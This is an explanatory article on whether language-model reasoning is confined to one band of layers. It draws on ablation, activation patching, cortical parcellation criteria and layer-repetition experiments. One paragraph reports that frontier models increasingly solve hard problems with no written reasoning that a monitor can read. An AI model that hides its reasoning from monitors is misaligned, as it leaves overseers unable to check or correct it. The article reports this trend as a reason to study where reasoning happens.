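# Is Reasoning in Language Models Confined to One Band of Layers? The Evidence Needed to Call It a Functional Area

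## What does it mean to say that reasoning happens in one band of layers?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It works through a stack of processing steps called layers, from about a dozen in a small model to 80 or more in a large one, and layers at different depths may do different jobs. The band hypothesis is that one unbroken run of layers, called a depth band, carries out reasoning and the layers outside it do not. The idea is modeled on neuroscience, where researchers look at a brain region's function, architecture, connectivity and topography before they call it a functional area.

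Published versions of the claim are often weaker than this. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, conclude only that abstract reasoning is "preferentially formed" in a middle stage. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) places reasoning in the late layers of models that take images, but offers its regions as a frame of reference, without precise borders. Stronger versions draw on experiments such as the one in *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, by the developer dnhkng (Ng), who topped a public leaderboard by running seven middle layers of Qwen2-72B twice.

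### From text to the next token

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a long list of numbers for each one. That vector is the start of the token's residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the steps. In layer l, the attention part reads a normalised copy of the stream h(l) and adds its output a(l). The feed-forward part then reads the new sum and adds its own output m(l). Together:

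h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final token by an output matrix, which gives one score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the software uses them to pick the next token. One trip through all the layers is called a forward pass.

Attention is the only part that moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel (32 in Qwen3-8B). Each head compares a query vector q from the current token with key vectors K from the tokens so far, turns the matches into weights, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of those tokens' value vectors V: softmax(qKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a key. The feed-forward part processes each token separately. It has thousands of neurons per layer, and each neuron responds to some pattern in the stream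 and adds a vector to the stream in proportion to how strongly it responds.

The plus signs in the equation mean that each layer adds to the stream instead of overwriting it, so layer 50 can use something that layer 3 wrote even if no layer in between touched it. An experimenter can therefore remove a layer and the rest will still run. It is also harder to say where reasoning happens, because a much earlier layer may have written the information present at layer 50.

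### One pass, or many

A model that has to answer 17 × 6 − 4 immediately must do all the arithmetic in one pass up through its layers. If it can write out its working first, which is called chain of thought, it can write 102 and then subtract 4. This changes what the model can do, because each token it writes goes back in at the bottom and passes through all the layers again.

When layer 20 attends to earlier tokens, it has access only to what their residual streams held on entering layer 20. It cannot use a result formed at layer 60 unless the model writes that result down as a token, which is then processed from the first layer. Csordás and colleagues describe chain of thought as recurrence through text, with the drawback that the model's state must be compressed into discrete symbols.

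The band hypothesis is about a single forward pass, the run through the model's layers that produces one token. If it is right, a model that writes a long solution goes through the band once per token. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some idea of how processing within a pass relates to the steps of a written solution. It tracks how cleanly a model's activations (the numbers inside it as it runs) separate the possible values of an intermediate result. The separation first improves in layers 13 to 15, while the model is writing the step that leads to the result, and then spreads through all the layers at the token that states the result.

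Many tests of the hypothesis blur the distinction. On GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems, models usually write out their solutions. If an experimenter removes a layer, it is missing for every token of the solution, and small errors can accumulate over hundreds of passes. Zhang and colleagues include a variant that skips the layer only while the model reads the problem and restores it when the model writes the solution.

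Where reasoning happens matters more now that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems with no visible reasoning for a monitor to read, a trend the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while earlier models solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes, according to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

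### Five claims in one

The hypothesis bundles together five claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest.

1. **Necessary.** Without the band, the model can no longer reason.
2. **Selective.** The same damage largely spares tasks that are just as hard but call for no reasoning, such as recalling an obscure fact.
3. **Unbroken.** Every layer between the band's first and its last belongs to it.
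4. **Sharply bordered.** At each edge, the importance of the layers for reasoning changes within a layer or two.
5. **In the same place.** Arithmetic, logic puzzles and questions that chain several facts all depend on the same layers of a given model.

A layer can be necessary for reasoning without being selective for it. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, found that deleting the first layer wrecks a model's predictions. But that layer is as necessary for everything else as it is for reasoning, so nobody would call it a reasoning area. Likewise, a band could be necessary and selective for arithmetic while logic puzzles depended on other layers.

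Localisation by depth is still plausible, because the assembly of words from their pieces does happen in one part of the stack. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) traces it in twelve models to the first 6–30% of layers. In layer 1, a few attention heads pass a weak signal from the preceding piece to the last piece of the word, and the feed-forward part combines the two. How deep the process runs depends on how the model represents word order, and hardly on the model's size. Reasoning is a much looser category than word assembly, though, and may not be confined to one part of the stack in the same way.

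### Ablation and activation patching

Much of the evidence about location is only correlational. For instance, *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) identifies features (recurring patterns in the activations) that accompany reasoning in Qwen3 models and finds them far more active in late layers than in early and middle ones. This does not show that the late layers do the reasoning. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that if a layer's activations can be used to predict whether a model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable there, but the layer does not necessarily compute it. Researchers have to intervene on the model to get closer to establishing what a layer computes.

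Ablation means removing a component, or replacing its output, to see what the model can no longer do. The simplest form for a whole layer s is zero ablation, which skips the layer by setting h(s+1) = h(s), so that it adds nothing to the stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, also lists mean, random and resample ablation, which substitute an average output, a random one, or the output from a different input. The choice matters because later layers were trained with the missing layer's output in the stream. When that output is removed, some of the drop in the score may come from giving later layers unfamiliar input and not from losing the layer's function.

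Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. For example, a model might run on a clean prompt, 17 × 6 − 4, and a corrupted one, 17 × 6 − 9, then run on one of them again with a single component's output copied from the other run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the direction of the copy determines what the experiment tests. If copying a clean activation into the corrupted run brings back the clean answer, that activation is sufficient to restore it. If copying a corrupted activation into the clean run spoils the answer, the component is necessary to maintain it.

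The two tests can pick out different components. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a small circuit that recognises "Nobel Peace", in which an attention head carries information about "Nobel" forward and a neuron combines it with "Peace". Copying clean activations into the corrupted run picks out only the neuron, since neither of its inputs is enough alone. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run picks out the head, the neuron and the word embeddings.

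Redundancy can make patching and ablation disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose three layers each write the same needed fact into the residual stream. Patching in any one of them restores the answer, but ablating any one changes nothing because the other two still supply the fact. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves more generally that, without further assumptions, neither measurement bounds the other. So a layer may contribute to reasoning even if deleting it does no harm.

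Testing a band one layer at a time can also miss interactions between components. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much single-site patching can miss. For the simplest kind of connection and interactions up to a fixed complexity, it misses 30% of the possibilities with two sites and 71.4% with five. In 171 of 185 runs on real models, patching both sites together made the predicted interaction more than ten times as visible.

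According to Joshi and colleagues, ablating a circuit shows the effect of that ablation on the prompts tested, which is "not yet a unique localisation". Ablating some other set of components might have had the same effect. This more cautious reading seems better than the one in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which presents patching as a route to "definitive causal claims".

### The rival hypotheses

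Reasoning may be spread over all the layers. Csordás and colleagues come closest to this view. When they skipped layers of Llama 3.1 70B one at a time, nearly every layer mattered for the next token. They also computed the average depth of the layers, weighted by each layer's influence on later tokens, on 20 problems at each level of difficulty. This average did not change as the problems got harder or chained more facts. But skipping layers in the second half of the stack hardly affected later tokens, so the two halves do seem to do different things.

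Another possibility is that processing changes gradually with depth, with no border between one kind and the next. Zhang and colleagues give a reason to take this seriously. They score how much components combine information rather than just preserve it. When they score the feed-forward outputs alone, the scores change gradually across the layers, and a pronounced middle region appears only once they add attention. This makes the border weak, because it depends on which half of the layer one measures.

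Reasoning could also happen in several separate bands. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers of Qwen3-8B one by one and saw the largest drops on GSM8K at layers such as 6, 23 and 35, which are far apart.

The rival that I would expect to give the band hypothesis most trouble

 is a general-purpose middle stage that every hard task uses. Lad and colleagues propose four stages common to the models they tested. The model assembles tokens into words and names, builds up features of the text, turns those features into candidate next tokens, and finally sharpens the choice. The borders are fuzzy, by their own account, and none of the four stages is specific to reasoning. On this picture a maths problem leans on the middle layers because it needs many features, and so would a hard question about grammar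 or history.

Finally, the specialised unit may be smaller than a layer. Neurons or heads that matter for reasoning could be scattered through layers that also do many other things. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) finds that, within certain middle-to-late layers, a fairly small subset of components accounts for a large share of the measured influence on reasoning. An experiment that only removed whole layers would make the layers containing such a subset look like a reasoning band.

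The hypotheses predict different results when an experimenter removes layers at successive depths and scores the model on reasoning and on an equally difficult control task. This comparison excludes the first layer or so, because removing it ruins performance on every task.

| Hypothesis | Effect on reasoning | Effect on the control task |
|---|---|---|
| One band | Large loss inside the band, little outside, steep edges | Little loss at any depth the band covers |
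| Spread over all layers | Similar loss wherever the cut falls | No depth where reasoning alone suffers |
| Gradual change | Loss rises or falls smoothly, so any border depends on the chosen cut-off | The gap between the tasks also changes smoothly |
| Several bands | Two or more regions of large loss, with dispensable layers between them | Little loss in those regions |
| General-purpose middle stage | Large loss in the middle | Equally large loss in the middle |
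| Scattered neurons | Loss wherever those neurons are common; removing them alone does similar damage | Whole-layer removal hurts; removing the neurons alone does not |

Only the control task can separate the first row from the fifth. A reasoning score alone cannot, however deep the dip in the middle layers, and adding more maths benchmarks does not help. To tell a band from scattered neurons, the experimenter has to compare the effect of removing the suspect neurons with the effect of removing the same number of other neurons from the same layers. A flat curve could mean that reasoning is spread thinly over the stack, or that it happens in a band whose layers can compensate for one another. Distinguishing these requires removing several neighbouring layers at once.

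## What does neuroscience require before it calls a region a functional area?

The standard for the band hypothesis comes from maps of the cerebral cortex, the folded sheet of nerve cells on the brain's surface. Anatomists have been dividing this sheet into areas for more than a century, and their estimates range from about 50 to about 200 areas per human hemisphere. The estimates differ partly because most maps relied on a single kind of evidence, so neuroscientists have had to think carefully about what counts as a border.

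### The FACT criteria

Van Essen and Glasser (2018), in *Parcellating Cerebral Cortex*, define a cortical area as a stretch of cortex that "differs reliably from neighboring areas" in at least one of four properties: function, architecture, connectivity and topography (FACT). Function is what the cells respond to. Architecture is the tissue's make-up, such as the size and density of its cells. Connectivity is where the area's nerve fibres come from and go to, and topography is any orderly layout inside the area.

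The model case is the primary visual cortex, or V1, which in the macaque monkey differs from its neighbours on all four criteria: function, tissue structure, connections and visual map. Many V1 cells respond only to a particular feature, such as an edge at one angle, motion in one direction or a small difference between the two eyes' images. The tissue contains a stripe rich in myelin, the fatty insulation around nerve fibres, and V1's boundary is "razor sharp" under the microscope. V1 receives input from the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eyes, and it has connections with 25 other cortical areas. It also contains a map of the opposite half of the visual field, in which neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points. As an electrode moves across V1 towards the next area, V2, the points that cells respond to move towards the vertical midline of the visual field.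 Past the border they move away from it again, so researchers can locate the border without examining the tissue's structure.

V1 is far from uniform. It consists of about 1,000 repeating modules, each about 1 mm across. Fibres from the auditory cortex reach the part that handles peripheral vision but not the part that handles central vision. Few areas have borders as clear as V1's. The outer border of V2, for example, is hard to see in the arrangement of its cells and is easier to locate by where the visual map reverses.

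*Structure–function relationships across scales* points out that the F in FACT refers to the function of a cell, not the function of the region. A region can therefore qualify as an area before anyone knows what it does. The band hypothesis instead starts with a function, reasoning, and looks for the layers that perform it.

### Why one kind of data is not enough

Van Essen and Glasser's distrust of maps drawn from one kind of data is consistent with the view that a difference in one property is enough to make an area. A single measurement can still put the borders of such an area in the wrong place.

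Two parts of the cortex can be active together and still compute different things, as happens when a person uses a hand. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen as a slow, indirect measure of nerve activity, and researchers often use it to find which parts of the cortex become active together. Hand use raises activity in the hand portions of four neighbouring areas, of which one handles limb position, two handle touch, and one handles voluntary movement. Activity in these four hand portions is more strongly correlated than activity in the hand and foot portions of any single area. An algorithm that used only these correlations would group the four hand portions into one "hand region" and split each area, although the four areas carry very different signals.

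Maps of the visual field also have problems. Researchers who mapped the visual areas of three owl monkeys in detail summarized one area as having a complete map of the half-field, but the upper part was not clearly present in one of the animals. Other anatomists have grouped the same pieces of cortex into different areas.

How researchers draw a border from the data also matters. Many fMRI studies outline the region where a response passes a threshold of statistical significance. Van Essen and Glasser object that this outline moves a good deal between datasets, while the place where the response changes fastest is much more stable. *Connectivity Fingerprints* describes a test that uses this idea. Researchers compared the connections of one spot in the parietal cortex with those of increasingly distant spots. Without a border, the similarity should decline steadily with distance. It dropped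 sharply instead, which they took as evidence of a border.

### The 180-area map

Glasser, Coalson and colleagues, in *A Multi-modal Parcellation of Human Cerebral Cortex* (2016), combined all four kinds of property. They mapped the cortex using scans of 210 people from the Human Connectome Project, a large imaging survey of healthy young adults. They used myelin content and cortical thickness as proxies for architecture, responses during seven tasks to measure function, and correlations in activity at rest to measure connectivity and some of the topography.

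They computed how steeply each property changed at every point of the cortex. A candidate border had to show a ridge of steep change in at least two independent maps, in roughly the same place in both hemispheres, and the ridge could not be a scanning artefact. Two neuroanatomists judged the candidates and sketched the borders, and an algorithm then adjusted each line to fit the data.

Area 55b, a small patch on the side of the frontal lobe, illustrates the method. It contains less myelin than the areas above, below and behind it. It responds strongly when people listen to stories, and the response drops steeply all around it. At rest, its activity correlates with that of a language-related area further back, whereas activity in the areas above and below it correlates with that of a different area. All three measurements put the border in about the same place.

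The finished map has 180 areas per hemisphere, 83 known from earlier work and 97 new. Testing the borders on the data used to draw them would have been circular, so Glasser and colleagues tested them on a second group of 210 people, unrelated to anyone in the first. In this group, 96% of the borders separated regions that differed by more than one standard deviation in at least two kinds of data. A program trained to recognise each area's combination of properties also found 96.6% of the areas in these people.

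The map does not show that all four properties change at the same borders, because the anatomists could rely on myelin and task responses for one border and on thickness and connectivity for the next. The layout also varies between people. Area 55b had its usual position in 89% of the first group, sat higher up in 4% and was split in two in 6%. When the program mapped the same person from two scanning sessions, the two maps had a median overlap score of 0.72 (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.96 for the average maps of the two groups.

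### Areas and networks

A different tradition starts from the links between regions. *Brain Networks and Cognitive Architectures* (Petersen and Sporns, 2015) describes the brain as a network whose nodes are brain regions, joined in pairs by edges. In a structural network, an edge is a bundle of nerve fibres. In a functional network, it is a correlation between the activity of two regions, which can exist without a direct connection. For example, activity in the left motor cortex and the right cerebellum is correlated even though signals between them pass through several other structures.

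Community detection divides a network into groups of nodes that have more or stronger links among themselves than with the rest. A common way to score a division is modularity:

Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ [Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m] δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

Aᵢⱼ is 1 if nodes i and j are linked and 0 otherwise, kᵢ is the number of links at node i, and m is the number of links in the whole network. The term kᵢkⱼ/2m is roughly the number of links to expect between i and j if the network were rewired at random with each node keeping the same number of links. δ is 1 when the two nodes are in the same group and 0 otherwise. So Q is the share of links inside groups minus the share expected there by chance.

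Suppose a network has six nodes that form two triangles joined by a single link, for seven links in total. If each triangle is a group, six of the seven links lie inside groups, a share of 0.86. Each triangle has half of all the link ends, so the share expected by chance is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and Q, the difference, is about 0.36. Moving one of the two bridging nodes into the other group lowers Q to 0.12, and putting all six nodes in one group lowers it to 0.

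However, a high score does not prove that the groups are real. Suppose the six nodes form a row, each linked only to the next. The row contains no groups, but cutting it in the middle leaves four of its five links inside a group and gives a Q of 0.30, nearly as high as for the triangles. Anything in which neighbours resemble each other will behave like this, including a stack of layers, so researchers who cluster layers need to compare their score with that of an ungrouped stack. Petersen and Sporns similarly warn that if region A is correlated with B, and B with C, then A and C tend to be correlated too, and this alone produces clusters.

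Functional studies of the resting brain usually find between one and two dozen communities of regions. Many match groups of regions that tasks activate together, but reading is an exception. Several regions, which some researchers call the reading network, reliably become active when people read but show little or no special correlation with each other at rest. The region that responds to written words belongs with a network for visual attention. Petersen and Sporns suggest that the brain assembles such regions when a task requires them, and that each is used for other tasks most of the time. Reasoning could well draw on regions in the same way.

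An area is a single patch with neighbours and borders, while a network is a set of areas, often far apart, that work together. One area can belong to several networks. The band hypothesis describes an area, because it requires the layers to be adjacent. The scattered layers that Song and colleagues found to matter most in Qwen3-8B would fit a network better.

### What damage can show

None of these maps shows whether a task depends on an area. To find out, neurologists have traditionally studied people with brain damage. In a single dissociation, damage to area A impairs task 1 and spares task 2. This alone doesn't show that area A is specialized for task 1. If a patient's score on logic puzzles drops from 90% to 50% while picture naming stays at 90%, the damaged area may serve logic, or logic puzzles may be harder, so that any kind of damage lowers the score.

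In a double dissociation, one patient has damage to area A that impairs task 1 and spares task 2, and another has damage to area B that impairs task 2 and spares task 1. Difficulty alone cannot explain both patients, since each task would have to be harder than the other. This still doesn't prove that the brain has a separate module for each task, because systems without modules can produce the same pattern.

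Lesion studies try to infer an area's normal function from what happens when it is damaged (Passingham, 2002). A more basic limit of this method is that a patient's behaviour shows what the rest of the brain can do without the area, which may not be everything a healthy brain does minus one function. This is a good reason to combine lesion studies with measurements in healthy people.

### Logic and language

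Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning…* to test whether people use the brain's language areas to reason logically. They scanned 29 healthy adults and tested two men who had severe aphasia, a loss of language, after extensive damage to the left side of the brain.

The researchers first located the language areas in each healthy participant by comparing the response to sentences with the response to lists of made-up words. The participants then did three reasoning tasks, each with a control. In the induction task, they had to work out the rule that changed one list of numbers into another (5, 7 becomes 7, 5, 7). In the control, they were told the rule and only had to apply it. The deduction task compared hard syllogisms with easy ones. An easy one might be "If the block is large, it is blue. The block is large. So it is blue." A hard one requires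 reasoning backwards, as in "If the block is large, it is not yellow. The block is yellow. So it is not large." The third task used geometric patterns and required both induction and deduction.

| Comparison | People scanned | Extra response in the language areas (% signal change) | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences against made-up words | 29 | 1.55 | < 0.0001 |
| Working out a rule against applying it | 17 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
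| Hard against easy syllogisms | 23 | −0.04 | 0.71 |
| Hard against easy patterns | 17 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Induction did produce a small, reliable response in the language areas, but it was no stronger than their response to reading made-up words. Compared with rest, both the easy and the hard syllogisms activated the language areas about as strongly as ordinary sentences did, because people had to read them. Without the easy syllogisms as a control, the language areas would have looked like a centre for logic.

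The two patients performed at or near chance on grammar tests and had trouble working out who did what to whom in a sentence like "The diver splashed the dolphin". But one solved 19 of 25 induction rules and the other 39 of 40, and neither differed significantly from 40 healthy controls of similar age. On a standard test of pattern reasoning, they scored 25 and 26 out of 30, about two standard deviations above the average for their ages.

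The agreement between the fMRI results and the patients' scores is stronger evidence than either result alone because the two methods have different weaknesses. fMRI is slow and may miss brief activity, and it cannot show whether an area is needed. The patients' scores do show that, but there were only two patients, and their brains may have reorganised after the injury. For the conclusion to be wrong, both methods would have to be wrong in the same direction for unrelated reasons.

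The case is less complete for deduction than for induction. The patients could not do the syllogisms, which are written in words, so the evidence on pure deduction comes only from brain scans. The patients also provide only a single dissociation, since they had lost language but could still do logic, and Kean and colleagues did not test anyone with the reverse pattern. Difficulty is unlikely to explain this dissociation, though, because the tasks the patients could still do are hardly easier than understanding a short sentence.

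Kean and colleagues also looked for the areas that did respond to reasoning, and found more than one system. Induction and the pattern task activated the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas that respond to many kinds of demanding tasks. The syllogisms did not engage this network, and the harder ones activated a different set of frontal and parietal areas. So in people, two textbook forms of logical reasoning depend on different areas, and one of them uses a general-purpose network. This counts against expecting a single reasoning region in a model by analogy with the brain.

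### The dispute over brain areas

Some neuroscientists doubt that areas should be so central to the study of the cortex. They argue that borders based on architecture seldom match those based on connectivity, and that many cognitive functions are spread widely over the cortex or follow networks and gradual changes that have little to do with areas.

Borders based on connections and those based on cell structure agree better in some areas than in others. *Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex using diffusion imaging* reports a good match between the two in a number of areas but a mismatch in the insula, a region folded deep inside the cortex. *Parcellation of the primary cerebral cortices based on local connectivity profiles* compared the two kinds of subdivision within primary areas, where they should match best. They overlapped by 77–80% in the motor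 cortex and 81–83% in the auditory cortex, but only by 51–59% in the cortex for touch.

*Parallel processing chains span cytoarchitectures to organize association cortex* (Gordon, Rajesh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) presents the most serious challenge to the idea that functional areas match areas defined by cell structure. The researchers had assumed that maps of function and cell structure disagreed because the imaging data were too coarse. They collected hours of scans from each of 27 people, analysed each person separately, and found that the maps disagreed even more. Most of the association cortex, which is the cortex outside the primary sensory and motor areas, contained small patches linked into chains. A single chain runs through several areas with different cell structure, and a single area contains patches from several chains. In most cases, averaging across people had hidden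 the chains. The two kinds of map agree reasonably well only in the primary sensory and motor cortex.

Averaging is a problem for the 180-area map too. *What is the relationship between functionally localized brain regions…* (Rahabi, Hutchinson and colleagues, including Glasser, 2026) examined four regions known to respond most to faces, places, bodies or written words. When the researchers located each region separately in every person, this selectivity was strong. In the nearest areas of the 180-area map, it was much weaker for places and bodies, and reversed for faces and words.

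Others object to how experiments isolate a function. Drijvers, Small and Skipper suspect that language will turn out to be distributed across the brain when studies use natural conversation, subtract one condition from another less often, and average less. Kean and colleagues used such a subtraction to find their language areas. The objection has less force against their evidence from patients, because the grammar tests show a severe loss of language however one maps it.

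Defenders of areas had answers to much of this before the latest findings. Van Essen and Glasser accept that the four properties do not always give the same borders, but they see no reason to conclude that the brain has unrelated maps for anatomy and function. In their view, some borders are just easier to see in some properties than in others. They also expect variation within areas. They consider the foot, hand and face portions of the motor cortex subdivisions of one area because these portions do similar computations for different parts of the body. *Principles of cortical areas and their implications for neuroimaging* (2024) likewise defends discrete areas against the idea that large-scale gradients organise the cortex, but it rejects the assumption that an area has a single function that corresponds exactly to a psychological concept.

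The defence holds up well for V1, where several kinds of evidence place a sharp border in the same location. It is much weaker for the frontal and parietal cortex, where human reasoning mostly takes place. The hope that better data would make maps of these regions agree has found little support. Neither side expects to find an area whose only function is something as broad as reasoning, which is the point that matters most for language models. A band of layers that did only reasoning would be more specialised than the areas the defenders have in mind.

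### From cortex to layers

The standard can still be useful for models, but parts of it do not carry over, most clearly architecture. Every layer in a standard transformer has the same parts in the same sizes, and the layers differ only in their learned weights, so a model has nothing like the myelin stripe that ends at the edge of V1. The neurons within a layer also have no meaningful positions. Swapping two of them along with their weights would not change what the model computes, so a layer cannot contain a map the way V1 contains a map of the visual field.

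A model's designers set the order of its layers, and each layer only adds to the residual stream, so adjacent layers will tend to look alike whether or not they do the same job. A change between two layers therefore counts as a border only if it is clearly larger than the gradual change that depth produces anyway.

Models are much easier to study than brains in one respect, because researchers can remove exactly the layers they choose, put them back and repeat the test on thousands of problems. Kean and colleagues had only two patients and could not choose which parts of their brains were injured.

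| Criterion | In the cortex | Closest equivalent in a model | Where the translation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Cells respond to different things on either side of a border | Heads and neurons respond to different patterns in different layers | FACT asks what cells respond to, while the band hypothesis names a broad ability |
| Architecture | Cell structure, myelin and thickness change | Statistics of the learned weights change | **Fails for the design itself**, which all layers share |
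| Connectivity | Each area has its own set of incoming and outgoing fibres | Layers differ in which earlier outputs they make use of | **Fails in part:** every layer has access to the same stream, and nothing flows back to earlier layers within a forward pass |
| Topography | Neighbouring cells handle neighbouring points | None within a layer | **Fails:** neurons have no meaningful positions, and the order of layers is fixed by construction |
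| Steep borders | A property changes abruptly, not in proportion to distance | A measure jumps between two adjacent layers | Works if the jump exceeds the normal drift with depth |
| Agreement between methods | Independent kinds of data put the border in the same place | Ablation, clustering and other methods pick out the same layers | Works only if the methods do not share the same built-in similarity of neighbours |
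| Replication | The border reappears in new people | The band reappears on new problems and in separately trained models | A second copy of a model is not a new individual |
| Double dissociation | Two patients with opposite losses | Removing band A harms only task 1, and removing band B harms only task 2 | Works, but removing an early layer also changes the input to every later one |

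## What happens when a band of layers is run twice?

If one band of layers does a model's reasoning, running that band twice might improve the reasoning. Layer repetition is based on this idea. It runs a band of layers a second time within one forward pass, without changing any weights. David Noel Ng tried this on Qwen2-72B in 2024. In *LLM Neuroanatomy*, Ng (2026) argues from the results that the middle layers are a "reasoning cortex" made of indivisible circuits.

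Ng got the idea from two odd findings. The first was that chatbots in 2023 could answer questions written in Base64, an encoding that turns ordinary text into unreadable strings, and could reply in Base64 too. Ng guessed that the early layers translate any format into one abstract form and the late layers translate back, so the middle layers could be devoted to reasoning. The second was Goliath-120b, a model that a hobbyist had stitched together from two versions of Llama 2. It worked even though it passed the output of layer 16 of one version to layer 8 of the other, an order that neither version was trained with.

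### The sweep

Ng described each setting by a pair of numbers (i, j). The model runs layers 0 to j − 1, then runs layer i through the last layer, so layers i to j − 1 run twice. In a nine-layer model, the pair (2, 7) means running layers 0 to 6 and then layers 2 to 8. Qwen2-72B has 80 layers, which allows 80 × 81 / 2 = 3,240 pairs.

A full benchmark run on every pair would have taken years, so Ng chose two quick tests that were as unlike each other as possible. The first had 16 arithmetic questions, such as the cube root of 74,088,893,247, and the model had to answer without writing any working. The second was EQ-Bench, in which the model reads about a social situation and rates how strongly a character would feel various emotions on a numerical scale.

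The arithmetic test gave partial credit, because models often get a long number nearly right and then drop the last digit. The scoring program padded the shorter number with zeros and calculated

score = (1 − |a − b| / max(a, b)) × (1 − p/n)

where a and b are the padded numbers, p is the number of zeros added and n is the length of the longer number. If the right answer is 4,302,459 and the model writes 430245, the first factor is almost 1 and the second is 6/7, for a score of 0.86. A setting could therefore raise the arithmetic score just by making the model finish its numbers.

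The pair (45, 52), meaning layers 45 to 51 are run twice, had the best combined score. Ng repeated these layers in a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-72B, and the resulting model came first on the Open LLM Leaderboard, run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

Ng reports the improvements as relative changes, such as 17.72% on MuSR. Converted into points on the leaderboard's scale, they are smaller.

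| Benchmark | What it tests | Without repetition | With repetition | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 81.63 | 79.96 | −1.67 |
| BBH | A mixture of hard tasks, many of them logical | 57.33 | 58.77 | +1.44 |
| MATH Level 5 | Difficult competition maths | 36.03 | 38.97 | +2.94 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 17.45 | 17.90 | +0.45 |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning about short stories | 20.15 | 23.72 | +3.57 |
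| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 49.05 | 49.20 | +0.15 |
| Average | | 43.61 | 44.75 | +1.14 |

The two largest gains are on maths and multi-step reasoning, as the band hypothesis predicts. But Ng gives no error bars, and the average rose by only about one point. The top four models on the leaderboard in early 2026 were all derived from his, but other people had trained them further, so we can't tell from their scores what the repetition contributed.

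### The argument for indivisible circuits

Ng's claim about structure is bolder than his claim about scores. When he repeated single layers throughout the stack, the model almost always got worse. If every middle layer did a little of the same refining work, repeating any one of them should have helped slightly. Blocks that were too long also failed. He concluded that the layers in a successful block are like the steps of a recipe. Repeating one step achieves little, but repeating the whole recipe gives the model a chance to improve its first result.

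Ng's clearest example comes from a newer model, GLM-4.7. When the repeated block started at layer 35, arithmetic improved solidly if the block ended at layers 42 to 45. Shorter blocks did not help, and the gains collapsed once the block included layer 46. Ng interpreted this pattern as a "math organ" with a border on each side. The same blocks did not help on EQ-Bench. He has since scanned other recent models and reports the same general pattern, with a different layout in each architecture.

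The results for Qwen2-72B itself are much less clear-cut. Arithmetic improved when the repeated block started almost anywhere, as long as it ended before about layer 60. Only repeating the first few layers or roughly the last 20 made it worse. Results on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional prediction, were less consistent, with a cluster of gains for blocks that ran from about layer 45 to layer 55. The lower border of the winning band therefore seems to depend more on EQ-Bench than on arithmetic, which weakens the case for calling the band a reasoning area.

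The GLM-4.7 result is a single dissociation, because Ng describes no region in that model that helps EQ-Bench without affecting arithmetic. It is also unclear what the result would mean for the band hypothesis. Predicting how a character feels in a complicated situation takes some inference, and if that counts as reasoning, GLM-4.7 does not do all its reasoning in one place. In smaller models, Ng never found a single block that helped across tasks. He thinks their functions are more entangled and that a separate reasoning region only develops in large models.

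A reader's informal rerun casts doubt on the recipe analogy. In the discussion of Ng's forum post, *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs* (dnhkng, 2026), the reader reported that repeating Ng's seven layers barely changed the overall score on a home-made set of questions, from 0.539 to 0.545. Arithmetic improved from 0.585 to 0.671, but reasoning fell from 0.636 to 0.600 and word problems from 0.350 to 0.272. Running layers 48 to 53 two extra times raised the overall score to 0.774. The reader also found that reversing the order of a block's layers made little difference, which would be surprising if each layer carried out one step of a recipe. These numbers are only suggestive, because an AI system wrote some of the questions and the reader tried many settings.

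### Repetition in other models

The developer xlayn reported a larger effect in *Duplicate 3 layers in a 24B LLM, logical deduction .22→.76. No training* (2026). Repeating layers 12 to 14 of Devstral-24B raised its score on a logical deduction test from 22% to 76%, on the GSM8K maths test from 48% to 64%, and on a programming test from 72% to 78%. Each score came from 50 questions. The gains in maths and programming amount to only eight and three questions, so they could easily be chance. The gain in logical deduction, from 11 correct answers to 38, is too large to be chance.

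It is unclear why the original model did so badly. The logical deduction test offers three, five or seven options per question, so guessing would score between 14% and 33%, and 22% is in that range. It would be odd for a 24-billion-parameter model to be unable to do these puzzles at all. It may have solved many of them but failed to give the answers in the form the scoring program required. The strict GSM8K scoring accepted only answers in a prescribed format. Repetition could have raised both scores by changing how the model presented its answers.

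More controlled experiments have found little or no benefit. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) ran every possible block of layers in Gemma 2 2B three times and tested the model on WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Every modified version scored below the original model's 68.75%, and some fell nearly to chance. They suspected that plain repetition pushes the activations outside the range the layers can handle.

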